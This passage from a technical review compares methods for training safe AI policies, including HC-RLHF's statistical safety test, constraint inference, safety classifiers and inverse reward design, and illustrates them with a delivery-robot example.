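It also treats the cost model as the definition of safety. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a low score, the test relies on that wrong score, and adding test prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Unlike Dai and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, so their data don't establish τ = 0 as the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

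The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test set, and that people will use the same kinds of prompts after deployment. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would have been about 4%. But all 30 models passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show the test catching an unsafe one.

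Chittepu and colleagues also tested a larger model once at each of five thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. Both methods used the same reward and cost models, so the stricter training constraint probably explains much of the difference.

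Other methods balance reward against cost after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that does this while the language model generates an answer, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

### Which approach suits which problem

An inferred reward is most useful when unsafe behaviour is bad but sometimes justified. If every route includes a ramp with some chance of landing the courier in water, banning that risk rules out every route, whereas a reward still lets the courier choose between ramps. The designer needs evidence about the size of the penalty, which a single environment often cannot provide. Villin and colleagues make the best case for inferring a reward when the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics.

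Constraint inference is better suited to a prohibition that stays the same while the tasks change. A delivery company might change its routes and deadlines every week but always keep its robots off the railway. The company already knows the reward for each delivery, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that its robots could learn the constraint from people who have never crossed the tracks. This approach depends on the known reward being right.

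A safety classifier has the advantage when people can judge a result but cannot demonstrate the task or say which step went wrong. It can also learn limits that depend on a whole trajectory, as TraCeS did. But it needs examples of unsafe behavior, and new labels as the policy changes.

Inverse reward design helps when the designer has little more than a written reward and a record of where they tested it, and can accept a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar.

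A designer can also combine these approaches. The courier's owner could compare dry routes to teach it about steps and grass, and use recipients' labels to train a classifier for damaged parcels. The owner could then test the finished policy with fresh labels, without relying on the classifier. If the true refusal rate were 1%, recipients would accept 300 parcels in a row less than 5% of the time, so 300 acceptances in a row would be good evidence that the rate is lower, at least in yards like the ones in the test.
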